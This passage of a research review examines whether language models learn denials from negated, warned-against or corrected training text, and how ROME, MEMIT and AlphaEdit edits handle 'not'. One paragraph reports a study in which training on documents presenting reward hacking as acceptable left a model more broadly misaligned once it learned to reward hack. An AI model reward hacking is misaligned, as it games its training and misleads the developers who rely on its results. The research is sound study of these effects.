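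Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest that the tags came to mean something like "is" and "is not". They call this an interpretation, not an explanation, because nothing in the second stage rewards the model for treating the tags that way. It also doesn't explain why ordinary warnings had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, even though models know what such warnings mean from the start. The reason may be that the random tags came with many questions whose answers depended on them, while nothing in the synthetic documents made the warnings useful for predicting answers. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason.

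### Unreliable speakers and fiction

A writer can also discredit a claim by attributing it to someone unreliable. Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent authority of their documents by using well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. This did not affect uptake. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce uptake on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason. None of the versions used a source known for being wrong, so the results are better evidence about the effect of adding authority than of removing it.

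A study of prompts suggests that models handle explicitly bad sources poorly even without any training. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with four options, together with a prediction from a source of stated accuracy. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

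3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25 per cent this equals 1, so the prediction should not change the model's answer. At 1 per cent it is about 0.03, and at 0 per cent the model should rule the option out. But both models moved towards the predicted option at 25 per cent and even at 0 per cent. Mentioning an answer made the models more likely to choose it, even when the prompt implied it was wrong. A training document that attributes a claim to a notorious liar may have the same effect, though this experiment can't establish that.

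There is even less evidence on fiction. In one informal test posted on a forum, attributing a document to a known fiction author reduced uptake of its claim more than flatly denying the claim did, but the person who ran the test later said this was largely due to differences in phrasing and to the model learning to disbelieve that one claim. Slocum and colleagues' conversations, in which the model had to pretend, also resemble fiction, but unlike in a novel or short story, the model itself plays a part. We can't conclude from either that models keep the contents of stories separate from their other beliefs.

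### Correcting the text itself

Unlike a warning, a correction can change what a document says. Tian and Rizoiu compared false and corrected versions of real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had made more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

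The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, the corrected posts or unrelated text. The 100 passages made up less than 2 per cent of the training text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without mentioning the false claim. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests. The models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36 answers, almost as few as the 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. However, none of the final models gave the right figure, 24, when asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires.

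A second experiment shows that a correction has to address the right part of the claim. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired each number (24 and 183) with each description ("charged" and "arrested for arson"). The arrest wording led models to assert arson arrests in 58 per cent of answers when the number was 24 and 67 per cent when it was 183. With the charge wording they never did, even when the number was wrong. So correcting only the number would have done little to remove the false claim.

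Tian and Rizoiu used 100 short passages about one story, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim. This difference in the amount of training could explain much of why correcting a document appeared to work better than putting a warning on it. A fair comparison would use the same claims and the same number of tokens for warnings, corrections and full rebuttals.

Correcting the claim in later training is less reliable. In the experiments on capitals, continuing to train on other text didn't remove the false answers, which rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 in one test. Training on true statements restored the right capital when the researchers asked for it directly. But in one version of the experiment, where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models picked the right city in only 10.8 per cent of games, below the 12.5 per cent expected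 from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction.

The corrected models rarely went back to the false capitals, choosing them only 25 times out of 825, but their yes/no answers had become almost random. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the models kept most of their ability, scoring 82.7 per cent. The severe failure therefore comes from a single set-up with three runs and may not be typical.

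Later training can also reveal effects that don't show up when the model is questioned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable behaviour that helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking in every kind of test, including debates. But when the researchers then trained it to reward hack, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had learned to reward hack without being trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it as intended.

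## Where can the word "not" enter a ROME or MEMIT edit?

Fine-tuning on a negated statement can change any of the weights being trained, so it is hard to predict what the model will learn. Editing methods such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) follow an explicit formula, so we can work out beforehand what a "not" could affect. Both methods store a fact at an address that the model computes from the text up to the end of the subject's name. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the "not" comes after the name, so it can change what the edit stores but not the address.

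### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues designed ROME after measuring which of a model's internal activations matter most when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown …", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they record the activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens, so that the model often gets the answer wrong.
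3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27 to about 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss.

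They also restored the attention outputs separately from those of the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons in each layer. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers then copies those facts to the position where the answer forms.

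There are exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing is an unreliable guide to which layer to edit, but the argument about "not" depends only on the choice of token. When Meng and colleagues tried editing at other tokens, the edits either carried over less well to reworded prompts or affected more unrelated facts.

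### The key, the value and the update

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first helps turn the information at a token into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which k is the key and Wk is the value stored under it. Facts about a subject are stored under the subject key, which is the key at the subject's last token. To change a fact, ROME computes a new value v and alters W so that it returns v for the subject key.

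The first step is to compute the key. Since it varies with the text before the subject, Meng and colleagues take an average:

k = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N short random texts placed before it, and k(·) is the vector that enters W at the last token. N was 20, and each text was 5 or 10 tokens long.

The second step is to find the value. With the weights frozen, they replace the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z and improve z by gradient descent:

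v = the z that minimises (1/N) Σ −log P_z(o | xⱼ + p) + D(z)

P_z is the model's probability with z in place, p is the prompt and o is the edit target. For the usual Darrieux edit, p is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and o is "English". D(z) penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a", which helps preserve the model's general information about who she is.

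The third step changes W. Let the columns of K be keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of V their values. The new matrix W′ has to return v for k exactly, while keeping the squared error ‖W′K − V‖² as small as possible. If the original W already minimises this error, then WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Adding the new requirement, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

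W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

and the requirement that W′k = v then fixes Λ:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the part of the new value that the old matrix doesn't already produce. C⁻¹ directs the change away from patterns that many other keys share. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which is why ROME's update is called rank-one. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. The overall scale of C doesn't matter, because C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and denominator.

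### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), so v − Wk = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the change to W has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this change to W gives a matrix W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which maps k to v.

The update also affects other keys. For any key k′,

W′k′ = Wk′ + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

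so s is the share of the edit that k′ retrieves. In the example, the key (0, 1) has s = 0 and still returns (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) has s = 0.6 and now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

This is why an edit normally has no effect unless the prompt names the subject. A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model wrote as if this were true when the prompt mentioned the tower, but otherwise behaved like the unedited model. But if two prompts produce exactly the same key, s = 1 for both, and they retrieve the same value because a matrix gives only one output for each input.

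### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. Like ROME, MEMIT uses gradient descent on the edit target. This finds the change to make to the hidden state at each subject's last token, at the end of a range of layers. MEMIT then spreads that change over the range, which is layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer supplies exactly the amount intended, each contributes a sixth of the total.

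Within a layer, MEMIT adds this matrix to W:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is the change in output that the layer should make for that key. C₀ represents the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT allows an approximate match, whereas ROME requires an exact one. If C₀ is the identity in the two-dimensional example, a single-layer update moves the output for k only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). This compromise helps when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9 per cent of facts with MEMIT and 50.2 per cent with ROME applied repeatedly.

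*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stronger protection for existing knowledge. It multiplies the change by a matrix P chosen so that Pk₀ = 0 for every key k₀ to be preserved. Then

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

and the old value stays the same. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is a key to preserve in the two-dimensional example. Ignoring AlphaEdit's additional penalty on large changes, the new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it now leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The protection has a cost when new facts conflict with preserved ones, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues report in *AlphaEdit+*.

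AlphaEdit changes how the edit treats other keys, but not how it computes the subject key or the new value. MEMIT computes its keys at several layers, but always at the subject's last token. An argument about how "not" can affect the key and the value therefore applies to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

### Why "is not" cannot change the subject key

The edit format has no slot for "not", so Liu and colleagues put it in the prompt. Their prompt is "The mother tongue of {} is not" and the target is "English".

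The following argument is a deduction from the methods, not an experimental result. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's initial vector depends only on the token and its position, and each layer updates that vector using only information from that token and earlier ones. The activations at "Darrieux" therefore depend only on the text up to and including "Darrieux". The model computes the same subject key for "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", because the prompts differ only after her name.

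This holds during both editing and testing. An edit on the negated prompt writes to the same address as an edit on the affirmative one, and both test prompts retrieve what is stored there. The argument would fail for a model like BERT, which processes text in both directions and can use a later "not" when computing its representation of the name.

The edited matrix also acts on later tokens, including "not" itself, and the keys there do depend on the negation. Any effect through these keys would be a side effect of the edit, because they belong to other words and ROME's use of C⁻¹ is meant to keep the edit's effect on them small.

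### What the negation does to the value

The "not" can therefore enter only through the value. The affirmative edit optimizes v to make "English" likely after "is", and the negated edit optimizes it to make "English" likely after "is not". Apart from the general penalty D, the negated edit's objective doesn't depend on what the model predicts after "is", so a value that makes "English" likely after both prompts satisfies it as well as one that does so only after "is not".

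Whether this causes a leak depends on gradient alignment, as in the experiments with tags. Let g₊ be the gradient of the log-probability of "English" after "is" with respect to the stored value, and g₋ the same gradient after "is not". A small step of size η on the negated prompt changes the log-probability of "English" after "is" by about

η g₊ · g₋

The affirmative counterpart therefore becomes more likely if the gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite ones.

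We might expect similar directions because models often complete a negated sentence with the answer they would give without the "not". One easy way to get "English" after "is not" is therefore to make English look like her mother tongue. Liu and colleagues suspect that the editing objective mainly links the subject's last token to the edit target, with little influence from the words in between. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* describes a related problem in affirmative edits. A model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft answered "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft had attended.

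This failure should be less likely in a model that handled negation perfectly. If the stored value encoded English as Darrieux's mother tongue, the model would avoid "English" after "is not", so the optimisation would have to find a different value. Even then, the edit would train the model to produce one particular word, which a denial doesn't require.

Another option is to keep the prompt affirmative and make the target "not English". ROME's published code accepts targets of several tokens and averages the penalty over them. The objective then includes the affirmative prompt, but the model can satisfy the objective by memorising "not English", as it can when fine-tuned on the whole sentence. The subject key is still the same.

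### When the negation comes first

In "It is false that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", "false" comes before the name, so the activations at "Darrieux" can reflect it. The key may then differ from the ordinary one, and how much of an edit it retrieves depends on s.

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised version of this share, which they call whitened similarity, in Llama 2. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompt reduced it from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9, but ROME edits still succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Rephrasing the subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and it lowered the success rate to 61 per cent.

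An edit can still work on a partial match because its value is usually stronger than it needs to be. As an invented example, suppose the model originally scores "French" 3 points above "English", and the full edit shifts the difference by 10 points towards "English". If the effect is proportional to the match strength s, "English" scores higher whenever s is above 0.3.

"It is false that" is only four words, so it will probably change the key less than 512 tokens of other text. That leads to two predictions:

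- After an edit on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", the prompt "It is false that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is …" should still retrieve most of the edit. The model will say "English" unless later layers make use of "false".
- After an edit that puts "It is false that" in the prompt, the plain prompt should also retrieve most of the edit. If its value favours "English" in both contexts, the affirmative counterpart will leak.

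ROME's design makes it harder for the key to carry the negation. In the published formula, the texts used to compute the key contain only random words and the subject, so "It is false that" does not affect the key. The published code does include any prompt text before the subject, but it averages the key over random texts placed in front of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the code also mixes this averaged key with one computed without the random texts, which caused some edits to disable the model. MEMIT's random texts are less varied. According to *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), they begin with one of a few set words, such as "The" or "Because".

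Even if "It is false that" changed the key a lot, the edit wouldn't produce a denial. The plain prompt would fail to retrieve the edit, and the model would give its old answer. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) shows how a mismatch between keys can stop an edit from working. In a group of difficult cases, a version of ROME that used averaged keys throughout often failed because the test prompt produced a different key. Adding one of the random texts from the editing stage to the test prompt raised the success rate to 91–100 per cent, depending on the model.

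The same limit applies to methods that take the key from another part of the sentence. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies a ROME-style update to the relation instead of the subject. A key computed at or after "is not" could distinguish it from "is", which would help prevent a leak. But an edit retrieved only after "is not" has no effect on a question without those words. To teach a denial, the edit would also need an objective for how the model should answer such a question.

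### What later layers can still change

Adding "not" to a prompt can change the answer even when the subject key stays the same, because the layers after the edit process both "not" and the stored value and can combine them. ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, numbering from 0, which leaves 29 later layers. MEMIT's last edited layer in GPT-J leaves 19. After an affirmative edit, for example, these later layers could make "English" less likely when the prompt contains "is not", as they sometimes do for facts the model learned in its original training.

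Yoon and colleagues found that "not" reduced attention to the subject in Gemma 3 12B, which suggests how this might happen. If "not" did the same in an edited model, less of the edited value would reach the answer after "is not".

For a negated edit, the same mechanism could make the leak worse. Suppose the measured attention head raises the score of "English" by its attention to the subject multiplied by the strength of the stored value. To add 2 points after "is not", where attention is 0.09, the optimisation needs a strength of about 22. After plain "is", where attention is 0.36, the same value adds about 8 points, so the edit would favour "English" four times as strongly in the prompt where it is wrong. A real model has many heads and may raise the score in another way, so this only illustrates how a correct response to "not" could worsen the leak.

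Repeated editing may also make later layers less able to correct the result. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that a long series of edits makes the edited matrices grow disproportionately, so the edited layers contribute much more to the model's output. A "not" strong enough to counter one edit might then be too weak to counter the same edit after thousands of others.

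## What happens when an edited fact or its test question is negated?

Editing methods such as MEMIT store a fact in the same place whether or not "not" follows the subject's name, so an edit on a negated statement could easily make a model assert the claim being negated. Liu and colleagues found that after edits on statements like "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English", models mostly completed "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is …" with "English". The effect was smaller on one of the four datasets, and the study did not test whether the edited models would call the claim false.

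### Four combinations of "is" and "is not"

Liu and colleagues edited two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared MEMIT, AlphaEdit and seven related methods (RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI). They took facts from four datasets, Multi-CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-CounterFact. For each dataset they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and adjusted the methods so that later batches would preserve earlier edits.

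They edited the model with either the ordinary prompt or a negated one, then tested it on both. For each of the four combinations, they counted how often the model produced the edit target exactly. This is stricter than the usual test in editing research, which only requires the target to be more probable than the old answer. The table shows the percentages for MEMIT.

| Model and facts | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" | Rectified efficacy |
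| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 11.7 |
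| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 23.7 |

Rectified efficacy is Liu and colleagues' summary score. They count the target as a success when the edit and the question match, and as an error when they don't. They then subtract each of the two error rates from each of the two success rates and average the results. For the first row, the four differences are 28.8, 16.7, 28.4 and 16.3, which average 22.55. The same figure comes from subtracting the average error rate from the average success rate:

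(98.2 + 97.8)/2 − (69.4 + 81.5)/2 = 98.0 − 75.45 = 22.55

The last two scores for Qwen differ slightly from the published averages, which don't follow from the rates in their own rows.

A model that outputs "English" every time scores 0, and one that outputs it only when the edit and question match scores 100. But the score can understate how well a model has learned a denial. After an edit on "is not English", the model could complete "is not" with "Japanese", and the resulting sentence would be true. A model that always did this but was otherwise perfect would score only 50.

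The most relevant test for leaks is an edit with "is not" followed by a question with "is". MEMIT produced the target 81.5 per cent of the time after a negated edit and 98.2 per cent after an affirmative one, so the "not" made only a small difference. The other methods gave similar results. On Llama with Multi-CounterFact, they ranged from 75.6 per cent for MEMIT-LTI to 86.4 per cent for AdaEdit and PMET, with AlphaEdit at 83.0.

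Models edited on negated prompts sometimes gave the target more often for the affirmative versions than for the negated prompts. After AlphaEdit edited Qwen on negated ZsRE prompts, the model gave the target for 68.7 per cent of the negated prompts and 75.8 per cent of the affirmative ones.

The Multi-CounterFact result is worse than it may look, because the collection's targets are false and the negated statements are therefore true. Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, is not English. If the edit had had no effect, Llama would normally have kept answering "French". Instead, editing it with true sentences led it to give the false answer about four times in five. By the looser measure, the false answer was more probable than the old one in 93.8 per cent of cases.

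### The dataset that behaves differently

On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama produced the target for 77.5 per cent of affirmative prompts after an affirmative edit, but for only 6.2 per cent of negated prompts. Across all nine methods, the rate for negated prompts ranged from 4.2 to 8.2 per cent. The leak after negated edits was also smaller, at 34.2 to 55.8 per cent.

In Liu and colleagues' table, every method makes its fewest errors on this dataset when applied to Llama, although they write that error rates are usually higher on it than on the others. The figures also conflict with their statement that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets.

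The results do not show, though, that the edited model handled "not" correctly in these prompts. By the looser measure, the new answer was still more probable than the old one for 80.3 per cent of the negated prompts. So in roughly three-quarters of cases, Llama ranked the new answer above the old one but output something else. If it had learned that the new answer was right and then applied the negation, it should have ranked the new answer below the old one.

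Liu and colleagues don't explain why this dataset is different. The model may complete the negated prompts with a different kind of word or phrase, as when BERT completed "The capital of X is not …" with "known". Answers that are several tokens long are also harder to match exactly, which could help explain the lower success rate on affirmative prompts. Both explanations are guesses without examples of what the model produced instead.

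### How much would an unedited model get wrong?

The study gives no scores for the unedited models on the four combinations. Its appendices use the models' original answers only to select claims for a separate true/false test. The missing baseline affects the two kinds of error differently.

When the edit contains "not" and the question doesn't, the baseline is how often the model would have given the target without the edit. This is probably low for Multi-CounterFact, because Meng and colleagues built the original CounterFact from false answers to which models gave a low probability, although those models were older than the ones discussed here. The baseline is higher for ZsRE, because its targets are meant to be correct answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target for 18.1 per cent of the ZsRE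 questions they used. Prior knowledge therefore probably explains some of the apparent leak on ZsRE, but nowhere near all of the 83.5 per cent.

When the question contains "not", the baseline is how often the model misreads negated questions about facts it already knows. Yoon and colleagues found rates of 37 to 71 per cent across the models they tested, the highest for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Llama model used here. Multiplying that 71 per cent by MEMIT's 98.2 per cent success rate gives an expected error rate of about 70 per cent on Multi-CounterFact, close to the observed 69.4 per cent. Using Llama 3.1's 87 per cent rate for unfinished factual sentences instead would raise the expected figure to about 85 per cent.

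So on this dataset, the model doesn't seem to handle negation any worse for edited facts than for ordinary ones. ZsRE's prompts, however, are questions. Llama 3.1 repeated its answers to 57 per cent of negated factual questions, so the expected error rate on ZsRE would be about 54 per cent, but MEMIT's was 87.0 per cent. The large excess could come from the editing, though part of it may arise because editing makes the model unusually confident, and confident answers are harder to negate.

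These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different versions of Llama and different facts, and because Yoon and colleagues accepted answers with the same meaning while Liu and colleagues required an exact match. A proper baseline would have required only asking the unedited model the negated versions of questions it can already answer.

The number of edits is another complication. Liu and colleagues say they kept their tests simple to avoid confounding factors, but each edited model had received 2,000 edits, which might weaken the effect of "not" in later layers. A test after a single edit would show whether the leak depends on the number of edits.

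The original ROME method isn't among the nine. It would probably leak too, because it computes the address and the stored value in much the same way as MEMIT. Making 2,000 edits in a row would be a poor way to test this, because ROME works badly with large numbers of edits. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare editing with fine-tuning on the same sentences, so we can't tell from their results which leaks more.

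### Completing a sentence and judging it

In the third column of the table, both the edit and the question contain "is not". Llama completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not …" and similar prompts with the target 97.8 per cent of the time. Because the edit trained the model on these same prompts and answers, this result shows only that the model can recall the word, not that it can learn a denial.

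Liu and colleagues' other test shows that recalling a word can be very different from accepting a claim. After affirmative edits, they joined each prompt to its target to make a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, relying only on its own knowledge, and to answer "True" or "False". If the edit had changed what the model took to be true, the model should have answered "True". This table compares MEMIT's results on the two tests, in per cent.

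| Facts | Llama produces the target | Llama says "True" | Qwen produces the target | Qwen says "True" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time but accepted the matching statement only 37.3 per cent of the time. With the other methods, Qwen accepted the statement 27.0 to 36.3 per cent of the time. On Llama, the acceptance rates ranged from 46.1 per cent for EMMET to 76.5 per cent for AlphaEdit.

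These figures are somewhat too low because of how Liu and colleagues chose the claims. They left out any claim that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept claims that it called true before and false afterwards. This removed some correct answers but no wrong ones. They also tested no other statements, so we can't tell whether 2,000 edits had made the models more inclined to answer "False" to everything.

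The gap also appears with other kinds of questions, not just true/false ones. Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. When the edited models could answer freely, they gave the new answer to between 58.5 and 78.0 per cent of questions, but they picked it much less often when they had to choose between the old and new answers. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. RLEdit, for example, greatly raised the probability of the new answer relative to the old one, yet the model often failed to choose it.

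Both tests asked the model to rely on its own knowledge or memories. That wording may have steered it towards what it learned in its original training, but this is a weak defence of the methods, because an edit is supposed to change that knowledge.

Liu and colleagues gave the true/false test only to models with affirmative edits. The obvious test of denial would be to edit a model on "is not English" and see whether it then calls "Her mother tongue is English" false. Multi-CounterFact would be a poor choice because an unedited model would already reject most of the dataset's claims.

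### Shortcut or misreading?

Liu and colleagues explain their results by comparing editing to an adversarial attack. In a well-known example, researchers add faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labels it a gibbon. People see nothing like a gibbon in the noise, but it works because the classifier has shortcuts, which are patterns that change its output without the usual meaning. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't require that change to go through the meaning of the sentence. Liu and colleagues think the edit is probably such a shortcut, from "Darrieux" to "English".

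The leak after negated edits is the best evidence for this, because the test prompt contains no "not" for the model to misread. But misreading could still affect the edit while the method is computing it, if the easiest way to get "English" after "is not" is to make the model treat English as her mother tongue. The edit would then exploit a weakness that the model already had, and the stored information could be meaningful but wrong.

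The true/false results count against the strongest version of the shortcut explanation, in which the edit only makes the subject trigger the target word, such as "English". MEMIT led Llama to call about two-thirds of the tested Multi-CounterFact statements true, although the answer "True" appears nowhere in the edit. A looser association between subject and target could still explain this, because it might make the model treat a statement containing both as more plausible. If so, an edit on "is not English" might also make the model call "is English" true, which is another reason to run the missing test.

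One earlier experiment does include a baseline. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes a small model, with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on sentences about an invented world. Some of the sentences contained "not", and others ended in "is true" or "is false". The researchers then edited facts by fine-tuning a small set of added weights with LoRA, and measured how far the model's probabilities broke the rules of logic. One rule is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1:

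p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

The average error on the negation rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. For sentences ending in "is true" or "is false", the error rose from 0.40 to 0.52. In one example, the edited model gave a high probability to a new university for the writer Grace Stone Coates, but still didn't accept the sentence saying that this was true.

So this model had trouble with "not" before it was edited, but the edits widened the gap between stating a fact and calling it true. That fits the comparison with Yoon and colleagues' baseline on Multi-CounterFact. However, the model was tiny and seems never to have learned what "not" meant, so its results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

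Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same negated edits in models that differ in how well they handle negation. If misreading causes the leak, the leak should shrink as models get better at completing negated sentences, whereas it should stay about the same if the edit bypasses the words between subject and target. Results from Liu and colleagues' two models don't settle the question, because Qwen leaked less than Llama on Multi-CounterFact but more on ZsRE.

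### Negated sentences that deny nothing

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, also edited a model with negated sentences, but for a different purpose, having found that models are too quick to reject sentences containing "not". Their test has 1,950 pairs of statements in which adding "not" makes a true statement false or a false one true. The model has to say whether each statement contains a hallucination. Adding "not" lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 76.5 to 55.3 per cent on answers to questions and from 78.3 to 45.0 per cent on replies in dialogues. Across the four models tested, it led to far fewer correct judgments that a statement was faithful and more correct judgments that a statement was hallucinated.

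The researchers tried to reduce this bias by using AlphaEdit to insert "negated knowledge" into Llama-3-8B. They used two sets of facts: 1,000 statements from the data used to develop ROME, and up to 1,000 facts from the background material of each test. They used GPT-4o to reword each fact so that it contained a negation.

Edits with the first set slightly improved performance on the negated statements and did little damage on most of the affirmative ones. Performance on affirmative statements fell in one part of the test, which used sentences from short biographies. Seo and colleagues conclude that editing didn't solve the underlying problem. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both significantly damaged the model's performance on affirmative statements.

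This doesn't show that a model can learn denials by editing, because the instructions to GPT-4o required each negated fact to keep the meaning of the original. For example, a statement that *The Secret Life of Bees* is a teen drama became a statement that it doesn't belong to any genre other than teen drama. A model that learned only to associate the title with teen drama would have learned the right thing. With "Her mother tongue is not English", the same kind of association would be a mistake, because it would link her to the language the sentence rules out.

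The first set of facts also had no particular connection with the statements in the test, so any improvement must have come from a general change in how the model treats negated sentences. The model may have become better at interpreting them, or merely less likely to call them hallucinations. Seo and colleagues' overall scores for the edited model don't show which happened.

### Asserting a fact and then taking it back

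An edited model sometimes denies the edited fact without being asked to. In one example, researchers edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to say that cricket was created in Australia instead of England. When asked where the game was created, the model answered "Australia", then added that cricket was actually created in England and concluded that England was the answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often edited models show what they call self-refutation, where a response asserts the new fact, explicitly negates it and ends without returning to it. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with false facts from MQuAKE and asked two kinds of question. In the direct questions, they asked for the fact and told the model to think step by step. In the harder ones, they offered the old and new answers as options and asked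 the model to talk about the subject as well as choose. A second language model then checked each response for self-refutation.

On direct questions, between 4.1 and 29.3 per cent of edits in Llama led to self-refutation, depending on the method. In the tests with two-step facts, the figure across both kinds of question was 24.2 per cent for MEMIT, 29.4 per cent for AlphaEdit and 47.3 per cent for AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning. For Qwen, it was 29.4 per cent with MEMIT and 30.8 per cent with AlphaEdit.

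These are percentages of edits, not of answers. Li and colleagues asked about each edit several times, and a single self-refuting answer was enough to count against it. If a model contradicted itself in 5 per cent of answers, independently each time, then with six answers per edit the score would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 per cent. The harder questions also remind the model of the old answer. On the other hand, the score covers only edits that had seemed to work, because Li and colleagues excluded those where the model never gave the new answer to a direct question.

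To test whether damage from editing caused the contradictions, Li and colleagues made unedited models begin their answers with "The answer is", followed by the false fact. Qwen then contradicted that opening in 95.6 per cent of cases. They conclude that the problem lies in inserting isolated facts, not in the details of any one method.

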